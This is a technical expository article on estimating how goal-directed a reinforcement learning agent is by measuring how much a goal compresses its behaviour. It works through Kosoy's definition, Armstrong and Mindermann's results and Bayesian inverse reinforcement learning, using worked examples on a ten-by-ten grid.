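# Practical estimators of compression-based goal-directedness in reinforcement learning agents

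## What does it mean to say that a goal compresses an agent's behaviour?

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system behaves as though it were pursuing a goal. Philosophers of mind have long argued about when it is right to say that a system has goals. AI researchers now study the question too, because many worries about advanced AI concern systems that pursue goals nobody intended. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) call goal-directedness a critical element of many concerns about harm from AI.

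One proposal uses data compression to measure goal-directedness. Suppose an observer must write down what an agent does in every situation it can meet. For some agents, a reader could work out the whole record from a short statement of a goal and a general method for pursuing goals. For others, any goal that made this possible would be at least as long as the record itself. Under this proposal, an agent has a goal to the extent that the goal shortens the record. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has given an exact version, but it depends on a quantity that no computer can calculate in general, so practical work uses computable substitutes. Most of that work concerns reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward.

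### A hundred cells and four actions

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually model an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Textbooks often include the reward in the MDP, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) leave it out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their definition suits the present question because an observer sees the environment and the behaviour but has to guess the reward.

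The running example is a grid of ten rows by ten columns, with cells numbered 0 to 99 row by row. The agent has four actions: up, down, left and right. Each moves it one cell, except that a move into the outer wall leaves it where it was. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A deterministic policy can be written out literally as a lookup table with one entry per cell. Each entry takes 2 bits to pick one of four actions, so the table takes 200 bits. There are 4^100 = 2^200 such tables, so no code can describe all of them in fewer than 200 bits each.

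Now suppose the agent takes a shortest route to cell 37 from wherever it starts. A reward function scores states or transitions, and a very simple one is enough here, giving 1 for arriving at cell 37 and 0 for everything else. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses rewards of the same form for the coloured balloons in its gridworld. Picking one cell out of 100 takes log₂ 100 bits, about 6.6, or 7 in whole bits.

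A planner turns those 7 bits back into a table. It is a procedure that takes a reward function and an environment and returns a policy. A standard planner computes the value of each action, which is the discounted reward that follows if the agent acts well from then on, and picks the action with the highest value. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that needs d steps to reach the goal has a value of 0.9^(d−1), so the planner always picks a move that shortens the distance. It can fill in all hundred entries from the number 37 and the map of the grid.

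The comparison of 7 bits with 200 assumes that the reader of the description already has the planner and the map. Even a simple planner, written as an ordinary program, would take more than the 193 bits it saves here. The planner is worth having because it works for every goal and every grid. On a grid of a million cells, the lookup table grows to 2 million bits and the name of the target to 20 bits, while the planner stays the same length.

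Ties can also lengthen the description. Each other cell in the row or column of cell 37 has one best move, but the remaining 81 cells have two, one vertical and one horizontal. If the agent and planner break ties by the same rule, the goal determines the whole table. If the agent breaks them in no particular pattern, the observer must add 1 bit for each of the 81 cells, plus 2 bits for the idle entry at cell 37, where the episode ends. The total is then 90 bits, less than half the length of the table.

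### Programs, priors and code lengths

These figures are all description lengths, meaning the number of bits needed to write an object down in a stated language. So far the languages have been ad hoc, such as "name a cell" or "list a hundred actions". Kolmogorov complexity uses a general programming language instead, so an object's complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) uses a variant in which no valid program may be the beginning of another, so a reader of a stream of bits always knows where a program stops. Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed in general, because a search through all the short programs would include some that run forever, and no general test separates those from slow programs that eventually stop.

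Changing the language changes an object's complexity by at most a constant, whatever the object is, because any general-purpose language can run programs written in any other through an interpreter, and the constant is the length of that interpreter. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this constant can be arbitrarily large, and that someone could design a language in which a favoured answer is the single character "0". For very long records a fixed constant hardly matters. On the small grid, where 193 bits are at stake, an interpreter a few hundred bits long could reverse the result, and the number of bits needed to describe the reward also depends on the language.

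A language also implies assumptions about which objects are likely. This follows from the Kraft–McMillan inequality, which *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) uses and which limits how many short codewords a decodable code can contain. If each object has a codeword of length L, the sum of 2^(−L) over all the objects cannot exceed 1, so the numbers 2^(−L) behave like probabilities. Conversely, any probability distribution yields a code in which an object of probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. A uniform prior over the hundred target cells gives each a probability of 1/100, hence the 6.6 bits. An observer who expects agents to head for corners might divide half of the probability equally among the four corner cells and spread the rest evenly over the others. A corner would then take 3 bits and any other cell about 7.6.

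A simplicity prior gives an object of length L a weight proportional to 2^(−L). Orseau and colleagues use such weights in the idealised form of their method. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the observed actions under a class of models, averaged over the class by its prior. Because lengths correspond to probabilities in this way, computing the marginal likelihood also measures how many bits the record of actions takes in that class's code.

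Agents make mistakes, so a description of their behaviour needs a way to record them. The usual way is a two-part code, which states a model and then lists whatever the model fails to explain. In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrates this with frames of 900 dots. Every frame is made from the same five black bars, with random noise that ranges from very light to heavy enough to hide them. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions takes far fewer bits when the noise is light, and slightly more than 900 when the noise has obliterated the bars. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version. He adds that giving each frame a proper name would not shorten the description, because a system with a name for every possible frame needs names of 900 bits.

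The same calculation applies to a grid agent that follows the "cell 37" table except at a few cells. Each exception takes about 8.2 bits, 6.6 to specify the cell and 1.6 to specify which of the other three actions the agent takes there. If we allow 7 bits for the number of exceptions, the goal plus the list is shorter than the lookup table for up to 22 exceptions.

### Why "optimal for some reward" is an empty test

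Defining an agent as goal-directed if its policy is optimal for some reward function doesn't exclude any agent, because every policy meets that condition. For any deterministic policy, even a table filled in by tossing coins, we can define a reward of 1 for taking the action in the table and 0 for any other. The policy then receives the maximum reward at every step, so it is optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the result with a planner that considers only the immediate reward. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* makes the same point with a creature that only twitches, since some utility function assigns 1 to whatever the creature does. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives an even more trivial case, in which the reward is zero everywhere and all policies are therefore equally good and optimal.

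The remedy is to include the reward's own description length. The prediction gain is the number of bits that a reward saves in encoding the agent's actions, compared with a model without a reward. The compression gain is the prediction gain minus the description length of the reward. The table below calculates the compression gain for the agent that heads for cell 37, with the lookup table as the comparison and a shared rule for ties.

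| Reward function | Bits for the reward | Bits still needed for the policy | Compression gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 for arriving at cell 37 | 7 | 0 | 193 |
| 1 for each of the agent's own actions | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 everywhere | about 1 | 200 | about −1 |

The tailor-made reward predicts every action, but only because it contains the whole table of the agent's actions, so it takes as many bits to describe as the table does. The zero reward takes almost no bits to describe, but it predicts nothing.

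A description can be much shorter than a lookup table without mentioning a goal, though. An agent that always moves left can be described by the single word "left". The fair comparison is therefore with a good goal-free model, one that predicts actions directly from observations. The goal-free model used by Orseau and colleagues predicts each action from the agent's last action and the kind of cell in front of it. That makes 24 contexts, so a deterministic rule of this sort takes 48 bits, and it captures wall-following well.

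If the goal-free model is made strong enough, comparing it with the goal-based one stops being informative. A planner with a reward attached is itself a program that outputs the policy, so if the goal-free model can be any program, its description of the policy is never longer than the goal-based one by more than a constant. Orseau and colleagues note this about their own idealised version, where the constant is the length of an interpreter for agents. An estimator therefore has to restrict the goal-free model, penalise computing time, or compare something else, as Kosoy's definition does with the lengths of policies that perform at least as well as the agent's.

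Measuring a goal's description length also requires a planner that someone has fixed beforehand. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who has to infer the planner and reward together, counting the length of both. One candidate pair consists of the zero reward and a planner that ignores its input and always returns the observed policy. They show that this pair is among the shortest that reproduce the behaviour, in any language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also show that reversing the sign of the reward and the planner together barely changes the length. On the grid, an agent that competently seeks cell 37 and an agent that tries to avoid it but gets every decision backwards have the same policy and nearly the same description length. They conclude that simplicity alone cannot recover an agent's goal, and that an observer has to add assumptions about how the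 agent plans. The estimators stipulate such assumptions, for instance that the agent takes a best action except for some fraction of the time.

### Dennett's stance and three separate questions

The idea of tying goals to prediction comes from Dennett (1981), who describes the intentional stance in *True Believers*. An observer taking this stance treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. In Dennett's view, any system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts really has beliefs and desires. He also saw the problem of the trivial reward. A lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent that wants to stay where it is, but attributing that desire to it adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew it would stay put.

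An observer can use this idea to ask which goal an agent pursues, how strongly it pursues that goal, or whether a goal describes the agent well at all. A method that answers one of these questions may not help answer the others.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its behaviour, in the form of a reward function. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterises the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and gives procedures for choosing among them. This approach assumes that the agent has a goal. If applied to a wall-following agent, with the hundred cells as candidate targets, it would still return the best-fitting cell, however poor the fit.

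A goal can compress an agent's behaviour to a greater or lesser degree. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish their measure from inverse reinforcement learning on this ground, since they ask to what extent a system optimises a goal. Suppose that one agent on the grid makes the best move 90% of the time and another only 50%, and that both otherwise pick at random among the remaining three moves. A model that treats the four actions as equally likely needs 2 bits per action. At steps where a single move is best, an observer who knows the goal and the error rate needs about 0.63 bits per action for the first agent and 1.79 for the second. The bits saved exceed the 7 bits needed to specify the goal after six such steps for the first agent and 34 for the second. Whether the goal compresses the behaviour therefore depends on how long the observer has been watching as well as on the agent.

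Measures of goal-directedness can also confuse how strongly an agent pursues a goal with how skilled it is at reaching it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) scores agents on grids by the share of their actions that are optimal, and that share falls as grids get larger and obstacles denser. An agent may have the same goal on a large grid as on a small one but plan worse. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that the measure MacDermott and colleagues propose conflates having a goal with being able to reach it. They allow that another method, which first estimates an agent's capabilities and then works out the best behaviour those capabilities permit, could in theory avoid this problem.

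Orseau and colleagues ask whether a goal is a good description of an agent at all, a question they say inverse reinforcement learning leaves open. In their informal examples, Newton's laws predict the path of a falling stone better than a wish to reach the ground does, because the wish does not explain the parabola. For a thermostat, "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally short. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, is a huge list of weights, and "it wants to win at go" is far shorter. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, address the same question by comparing how likely a policy is to result from optimising a randomly drawn reward with how likely it is to be drawn at random itself. Most of the computable estimators address this question or the question of strength,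 and many take the candidate goals as given.

Critics doubt that there is an observer-independent answer to whether a goal describes a system's behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) holds that one system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, which casts doubt on whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score measures only the fit between a formal model and the system it models. Dennett would partly agree, since he holds that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that its success or failure at prediction is an objective fact. Compression scores can likewise depend on the observer's choice of language, planner and goal-free model, but observers who make the same choices must get the same number of bits for the same behaviour.

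## What exact quantity are the estimators trying to approximate?

A compression gain depends on the observer's choice of planner, candidate goals and goal-free model. Kosoy's definition leaves the observer much less to choose. The planner is always an ideal optimiser, the candidate goals are all the utility functions that a program can compute, and the score is the highest that any of them achieves. Kosoy first called this score goal-directed intelligence, written g. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), her plan for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, revises it and renames it the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure.

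### The formula term by term

For a policy π, the revised definition is

g(π) = sup over U and M of [ min { K(π′) : V(π′) ≥ V(π) } − K(U, M) ]

U is a utility function, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every infinite history of observations and actions. One example is a discounted sum of rewards, scaled to fit that range. M is a universal machine, in effect a general-purpose programming language, that supplies a prior, meaning the initial beliefs about the environment that the observer attributes to the agent. V(π) is the expected utility of following π under those beliefs. K is Kolmogorov complexity in one fixed reference language, and K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that outputs U and M together. "Sup", short for supremum, is the highest value that the bracket reaches or approaches.

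The prior is a Solomonoff prior, which is a simplicity prior over environments. It mixes every program in the language M that could be producing the agent's observations. An agent that always maximises expected utility under such a prior is called AIXI, after Marcus Hutter's model of ideal agency.

An observer with unlimited computing power would compute the bracketed term for each candidate pair (U, M) by calculating the expected utility of π, finding the shortest program for any policy that does at least as well, and subtracting the length of U and M from the length of that program. The observer would keep the best result across all pairs.

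The competing policy π′ has to do at least as well as π, but it can take different actions. Suppose an agent on the ten-by-ten grid takes a shortest route to cell 37 except in ten cells, where it steps the wrong way. A two-part code has to list those ten exceptions. Under g, a policy without the exceptions qualifies as π′ because it does better than the agent. It is also shorter, so the mistakes add nothing to the agent's score.

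The formula bounds g(π) from above and below. Since π counts as one of its own competitors, the shortest competitor is never longer than π, so g(π) cannot exceed K(π) by more than a constant. For the lower bound, consider a utility function that gives every history the same value. Every policy does equally well under it, so both the shortest competitor and the utility function take only a few bits to describe, and g(π) never falls far below zero.

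A score near zero can arise in two ways. The policy's description may already be so short that describing it through a goal can't shorten it, as with the agent that always moves left. Or the policy may have a long description but not serve any short goal especially well, as one would expect of a table filled in at random. Xu and Rivera state that random policies get near-zero g, which is plausible, but Kosoy's general version of the claim is a conjecture.

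When g is large, there is some fairly simple goal and prior for which every policy as good as π takes at least about g more bits to describe than the goal and prior together. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests reading g as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. According to Kosoy, there are computable policies with arbitrarily high g, and for some of them g is about equal to the policy's full description length.

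The score g is infinite when no program can match π, as with AIXI. A computable policy cannot have infinite g, because the finite length of its own program limits the score.

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines a measure that sums an agent's performance over every computable environment, weighting each environment μ by 2^(−K(μ)). Each environment sets its own rewards, whereas g is based on the goal that best fits the agent. Their measure also depends heavily on the choice of programming language. Kosoy points out that for some universal machines AIXI, the top-scoring agent, repeats a single action forever, because under its prior every other action leads to permanently low reward. By contrast, changing the reference language changes g by at most a constant, since the supremum covers every M.

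### A short planner could cancel the gain

Kosoy herself raised a serious difficulty with this approach. For any computable prior ζ, a program made up of a planner, U and ζ can output the optimal policy for U under ζ. Its length is about K(U) + K(ζ) + c, where c is the length of the planner. An optimal policy does at least as well as π, so it is among the competitors. The shortest competitor is therefore no longer than this program, and subtracting K(U) + K(ζ) from its length leaves at most c. This is true for every utility function, computable prior and agent, so a chess champion and a creature that only twitches would both score between zero and c.

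Her first proposed solution was an alternative measure of complexity that adds terms for time and memory to a program's length. These terms cover both running the policy and any computation done beforehand, such as training. The time term is logarithmic, so a brute-force search over n bits adds about as much complexity as writing out the n bits. "Search for the best policy" is a short program, but the computation it needs makes it complex on this measure. Evaluating the utility function may take much less computation, so a gain can reappear.

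Kosoy at first believed that this was the only remedy, but then found that plain program length also works if the prior is uncomputable. Each hypothesis in a Solomonoff prior is a program, but the mixture is uncomputable for the same reason that Kolmogorov complexity is. "The optimal policy for U under the prior of M" is still a short description of a policy, but a planner cannot compute the policy's actions from it. K is defined only over programs, so this description does not count as a short competitor.

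A commenter under *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposed a short competitor that would run through all finite-state machines up to some size and imitate whichever did best on U and M. Kosoy replied that the competitor could not measure how well each machine did, because that calculation involves the Solomonoff prior. It could approximate the prior if it had some digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts, but those digits would add to its length.

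If g is high, say 500, any policy that matches π must contain about 500 bits that no program could derive from U and M alone. Unless the measure penalizes computation, planning that a short program could do given unlimited time doesn't raise g, however much computation the agent spends on it.

The quantity also has to include the description length of the prior, since an observer could otherwise make any policy π optimal by choosing beliefs under which the first departure from π leads to permanent disaster. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents in the AIXI family, includes an example of such a "dogmatic" prior, which stops the agent from exploring. Unlike a passive learner, which can overcome a bad prior with enough data, an agent that never tries the alternatives may never get the data it needs, even if its prior gives some weight to every hypothesis.

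In the first version of g, Kosoy subtracted a term for the attributed prior's divergence from a Solomonoff prior, which becomes infinite if the attributed prior rules out something that the Solomonoff prior allows. The revised formula admits only Solomonoff priors and subtracts the length of the machine M. Rigging M so that every departure from π looks disastrous requires writing π into M, which raises K(U, M) to about K(π) and cancels the gain.

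### What remains on a known grid

In reinforcement learning experiments, the observer usually knows the environment completely. If the known MDP replaces the Solomonoff prior in the formula, and the MDP is finite, the original difficulty returns, because standard planning algorithms compute an optimal policy for any reward. Every policy's score is therefore at most the length of the planner.

The limit is even tighter on an open grid. Cell 37 is in row 3 and column 7, counting from zero, so moving vertically to row 3 and then horizontally to column 7 reaches it by a shortest route. The two numbers take the same 7 bits as the goal, so they cancel. This leaves only the rule, which is a few comparisons and does not involve planning or reward. On a grid of a million cells, describing the policy by its goal takes nearly 2 million fewer bits than the lookup table, but the modified g is still only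 the length of that rule.

Any estimator meant to behave like g on a known MDP therefore needs either a restricted policy language that excludes or penalizes the planner, or a penalty on running time. Finding the shortest competitor in such a language is a separate problem that introduces its own errors.

Limiting the agent's horizon has a similar effect even when the prior is uncomputable. A commenter proposed restricting g to utility functions whose values a program can always compare exactly. Kosoy answered that such functions could depend on only finitely many steps, which excludes even ordinary discounting. The optimal policy would then have a finite description and g would have an upper limit, and she doubted the result would be useful.

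Measuring program length without counting computation time also causes trouble for trained agents. If a script trains a neural network in a simulator and a seed determines every random choice, then the script, simulator and seed form a program that outputs the network. The length of that program puts an upper limit on K(π), and hence on g, even if the network has billions of weights.

Another commenter applied the same reasoning to deliberate optimisers. A computable approximation to AIXI needs only a general algorithm, the utility function and a number n that sets the quality of the approximation. Feeding n into a very fast-growing function improves the approximation enormously and adds only a few bits. Such an agent could pursue its goal extremely well and still score little more than the length of the algorithm and of n. The commenter called the argument heuristic because it assumes that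 an equally good approximation aimed at another goal would serve that goal at least as well. Kosoy accepted the point and said she therefore expects the version of g without computational limits to be only a toy model. A realistic version would use a measure that accounts for the computing resources used.

### Rewards that fit any policy

The problem that every policy is optimal for some reward also came up in the discussion of Kosoy's first proposal. A commenter described a reward that the agent receives only if it has so far acted exactly as π would. This reward is a thin wrapper around π, so π is never more than a few bits longer than the reward. The commenter concluded that the policy could never be much more complex than the reward, so g could never be large.

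Kosoy replied that the conclusion holds only for the contrived reward. Like the tailor-made reward on the grid, the wrapper is about as long as π, so the bracket is about zero. Since g takes the best case over all utility functions, one candidate that scores zero does not lower g. A policy gets a high score if some other utility function is much shorter than every policy that serves it equally well. The commenter had counted a small overhead as a success for the contrived reward, but Kosoy required the overhead to be "substantially negative".

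### Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann reach a more pessimistic result by not assuming a particular planner. Their observer knows a human's entire policy and the environment, and wants to split the policy into a planner and a reward. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. This holds because a planner may ignore the reward and always return the same policy.

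This matters for anyone who wants to act on the human's behalf. Regret is the difference between the best achievable return and the return a policy actually gets. According to a result by Everitt and colleagues, whatever policy a helper follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible. If observation leaves every reward function open, the helper cannot rule that one out.

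Armstrong and Mindermann then show that a preference for simplicity does not solve the problem. At least three degenerate pairs of planner and reward reproduce any policy π. The first combines zero reward with a planner that always returns π. The second combines a reward for π's own actions with a greedy planner, which maximises immediate reward. The third combines a penalty for π's own actions with an anti-greedy planner, which minimises immediate reward.

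Armstrong and Mindermann show that these degenerate pairs are short by starting from the shortest planner-reward pair that yields π. Applying that planner to its reward gives π. Wrapping π in a planner that ignores its input, and adding the zero reward, gives the first degenerate pair, and similar steps give the other two. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if these operations, and flipping the signs of both planner and reward, never add more than c bits. In such a language, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the shortest pair that yields π. Flipping the signs of any other pair also changes its length by at most c bits.

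They also believe that the pair a sensible person would endorse is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, but this is a conjecture. They argue that human biases are full of numerical detail, that judgements of rationality differ between cultures and even within one person, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for extracting values from behaviour. This suggests that a sensible pair contains information that the policy does not. But more information need not mean a longer description. The laws of physics and an initial state contain information about events that never happened, which a list of actual events does not, yet they may still be the shortest way to generate that list.

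Kosoy's first remedy, penalizing computation by adding running time to the length, does not remove the degenerate pairs. The planner that always returns π runs about as fast as π itself, and Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the other two pairs also remain if planners can read the reward's source code.

The result does not carry over to g. The planner in g is always an expected-utility maximiser, so there is no planner to adjust. Also, g maximises the difference between two lengths, whereas a simplicity prior over pairs minimises their total. The table shows what the formula for g gives when the utility function is each pair's reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

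| Planner and reward | Total length of the pair | Value of the bracket in g |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always returns π; zero reward | about K(π) | about 0 |
| Greedy; rewards π's own actions | about K(π) | about 0 |
| Anti-greedy; penalises π's own actions | about K(π) | about −K(π) |
| Optimiser; simple goal U, for which π is optimal | at least about K(π) | positive if every equally good policy is longer than U and M |
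| Anti-optimiser; the reverse of U | about the same as for U | about −K(U, M) |

The last row shows that g distinguishes a goal from its opposite. If π is optimal for U, it does as badly as possible on the reverse of U, so any policy, even a trivial one, does at least as well. Under the measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose, by contrast, a policy that does as badly as possible on a utility function can be just as goal-directed with respect to it as one that does as well as possible. They add that one might prefer to give the worst-performing policy a negative score.

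Fixing the planner, however, means that an agent that seeks cell 37 but gets every decision backwards can only count under g as one that competently avoids the cell. The definition builds in the kind of assumption about planning that Armstrong and Mindermann want observers to add. That assumption may be reasonable for a trained agent whose designers know roughly how it plans, but it is much more doubtful for a person with systematic biases.

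Different combinations of beliefs and desires in g can also explain the same behavior. An agent may avoid a corridor because it dislikes the corridor or because its prior predicts a trap there. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* acknowledges that the utility function and prior can change together in some ways without changing the decision problem, and suggests inferring a kind of product of the two rather than each separately.

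### What Kosoy has not proved

Kosoy disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann about whether behaviour can reveal a utility function. Her argument uses a simpler score, g₀, in which the prior is fixed and the supremum is taken over utility functions alone. The natural candidates for an agent's goal are then the utility functions at or near the supremum. She doesn't expect this to give a stable answer for something like a rock, but hopes it will as g₀ becomes very large.

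Kosoy stated this hope as a conjecture about the extreme case. If a single policy is the AIXI policy for two computable utility functions, then around every history one function should equal the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. A reader asked whether one could alter the utility function somewhere far from anything the optimal policy does, and Kosoy agreed that this refutes the conjecture. The second function can be identical to the first except that it is zero everywhere after an action the policy never takes. She has marked the conjecture as false as stated but thinks other versions may be true.

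Another reader found a counterexample for a different class of utility functions, but its optimal policy repeats one action and has a finite g₀, so it does not settle the question for policies with an infinite score. Kosoy had also come to think that the formal statement of an earlier uniqueness conjecture, which covered policies with high but finite scores, was false.

Kosoy conjectures that if a program turns coin tosses into policies, the average g of those policies is at most about the length of the program. The conjecture is still open, and a proof would support the claim that goal-directed behaviour rarely arises by chance. It is also not known how densely the possible scores are spaced. For a policy that a machine with n states can carry out, g is at most of order n log n, but Kosoy does not know whether any such policies come close to that limit.

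Kosoy also describes a variant, g′, that is directly relevant to sampling-based estimators. It replaces the length of the shortest competitor with the negative logarithm of the probability that a policy drawn from a simplicity prior does at least as well as π. Up to a constant, g′ is never larger than g, because the shortest competitor alone contributes a probability of about 2^(−K(π′)). Whether the two always agree to within a constant is an open problem. In a later review, she lists progress on several other parts of the agenda but none on g.

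## How does inverse reinforcement learning with a simplicity prior produce a score?

Kosoy's definition takes the best result over every utility function that a program can compute. Practical estimators start from a much smaller set of candidate rewards that the observer chooses. The observer gives each candidate a prior weight and calculates how well the weighted candidates together predict the agent's actions. The method comes from inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers have been interested in short descriptions from the start. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes Ng and Russell's remark that the reward function "often provides a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than a policy learned by imitation.

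### A probability for every reward

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), argue that an observer rarely has enough evidence to settle on one reward function. In their example, an agent keeps returning to one state. From there, it lands back in the same state 40% of the time and in each of two others 30% of the time. The agent may value that state, or it may value one of the other two and return only because that is the way to reach it. Ramachandran and Amir therefore compute a probability for each reward function.

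The calculation starts with a prior over rewards. It then needs a likelihood, the probability of the observed actions if a given reward R were the agent's real one. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the agent is trying to maximise its total reward and that its policy doesn't change over time. They model it with a Boltzmann policy:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a, R)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b, R))

Here Q(s, a, R) is the discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum is over all available actions b. The rationality parameter β represents how much the observer trusts the agent to pick good actions. Multiplying these probabilities over all steps gives the likelihood of the whole record.

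On the ten-by-ten grid, suppose the candidate reward is 1 for arriving at cell 37, the discount factor is 0.9 and β is 20. Under the Boltzmann model, an agent in cell 97, six steps directly below the target, moves up with probability 0.66. Bumping into the bottom wall delays arrival by one step and has probability 0.20, while moving left or right delays it by two steps and has probability 0.07 each. In cell 47, one step from the target, the probability of moving up rises to 0.94, because discounting makes the same delay reduce the return more when the agent is close to the reward. The model therefore predicts more mistakes where they reduce the return less.

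By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a reward after seeing the actions is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer who knows nothing, and a Laplacian prior, which concentrates near zero, when most states probably carry negligible reward. For dungeon adventure games they use a prior in which neighbouring states tend to have similar rewards. None of these is a simplicity prior in the strict sense of 2^(−L), but a prior that favours some rewards gives them shorter descriptions. Under the Laplacian prior, for instance, each state adds to the description length in proportion to the size of its reward. Ramachandran and Amir prove that Ng and Russell's original algorithm returns the most probable reward under this prior, provided that the agent's policy is optimal and completely known.

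They tested the method on random MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states. One simulated agent had learned a nearly optimal policy by trial and error, and another planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. Both the rewards the method recovered and the policies it derived from them were closer to the true ones than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm. These results address only which goal an agent has.

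### The constant that samplers ignore

To turn "proportional to" into an actual probability, Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the observed actions averaged over all rewards. Ramachandran and Amir call the normalising constant hard to compute. They don't need it, because their sampling algorithm compares rewards two at a time and the constant cancels. But an observer who wants to know whether any goal describes the agent needs exactly this average, the marginal likelihood. With a simplicity prior over a countable set of rewards it is

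P(actions | states) = Σ_R 2^(−L(R)) · P(actions | states, R)

The negative base-2 logarithm of this sum is the number of bits needed to record the actions in a code built from the whole set of goals.

A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. The marginal code is therefore never longer than the two-part code for any reward R, whose length is L(R) plus the bits needed for the actions given R. It is much shorter than the best two-part code when many rewards fit about equally well.

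Suppose the agent starts in cell 97 and the observer has seen it move up four times, to cell 57. The observer gives all hundred cells equal weight as targets and assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and breaks ties at random. If the target is one of the six cells in column 7 from row 0 to row 5, the four moves have probability 1. If it is one of the other 54 cells in those rows, up is one of two equally good moves each time, so the probability is 1/16. If it is in a lower row, the probability is 0. The marginal likelihood is (6 + 54/16)/100, about 0.094, and the code length is 3.4 bits. The two-part code takes 6.6 bits because it has to name a single target, even though six fit the moves equally well. Compared with the 8 bits that random choice takes, averaging over all the targets saves 4.6 bits and the best single target saves 1.4, so an observer can have fair evidence that the agent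 is pursuing a target well before knowing which one.

The marginal likelihood also avoids a fault of the posterior mean, the single reward that Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm returns. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a result by Choi and Kim that the best policy for the mean reward can contradict the observed behaviour, because the mean includes a possibly infinite number of rewards that don't fit that behaviour. The marginal likelihood averages predictions instead of rewards, so a reward that predicted the wrong actions adds almost nothing to the average.

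The observer can leave out the environment's transition probabilities. They don't depend on the reward, so they cancel in the posterior, as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. They also cancel in a comparison with a goal-free model of the same agent. The sum in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula must stay, because it changes with the reward and the action probabilities would not add up to 1 without it. Ramachandran and Amir fold these sums into their constant and ignore them when they sample, but a code length must include them.

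For most priors, the average can't be computed exactly. According to *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), exact inference over rewards is intractable even in the simplest setting, and the sampling methods used instead have their own drawbacks. Orseau, McGill and Legg avoid this problem in *Agents and Devices* by choosing very few goals and a model of mistakes that makes the rest of the calculation easy.

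### Scoring the goals

Orseau and colleagues use a gridworld with walls, four balloons of different colours and a triangle that moves up, down, left or right. Each balloon defines one candidate goal. For each goal, they solve the MDP and note which actions are best in every cell. They model the triangle's behaviour with an epsilon-greedy policy, which takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε, split evenly among ties, and one of the remaining actions with probability ε, also split evenly. The textbook version lets the random move be a best action too, but they exclude this so that they can average over ε.

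The observer doesn't know how often the agent slips, so the model treats every ε between 0 and 1 as equally likely and averages. If the record has T steps and the agent takes a best action in T⁺ of them, the average of (1 − ε)^(T⁺) · ε^(T − T⁺) is a standard integral, the Beta function, and equals 1 / [(T + 1) · C(T, T⁺)]. C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose T⁺ steps out of T. Writing n for the number of best actions at a step, the probability of the record under one goal is

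- 1/n for each step where the agent took a best action,
- times 1/(4 − n) for each step where it did not,
- times 1 / [(T + 1) · C(T, T⁺)].

If each of 20 steps has a single best action and the agent takes it 18 times, the 18 best actions contribute a factor of 1 and the two mistakes contribute 1/3 each. T + 1 is 21, and there are 190 ways to place two mistakes among 20 steps. The probability is therefore 1/(9 × 21 × 190), or 1/35,910, which corresponds to 15.1 bits.

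These bits describe the agent's mistakes. It takes 4.4 bits to state that there were two, out of 21 possible totals, 7.6 to state the steps at which they happened, and 3.2 to state which wrong actions the agent took. An observer who knew in advance that ε was 0.1 would need 12.6 bits, so not knowing the error rate adds about 2.6. Naming the goal adds at most 2 bits, because the four goals have equal weights of 1/4. The total is about 17 bits, against 40 for a model that treats all four actions as equally likely. In a record of only 20 steps, the goal still saves bits with as many as 10 mistakes.

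The formula sensibly scores a reward that is zero everywhere as slightly worse than random choice. Every action is best under that reward, so each step takes 2 bits to encode, and averaging over ε adds another 4.4 bits on a 20-step record.

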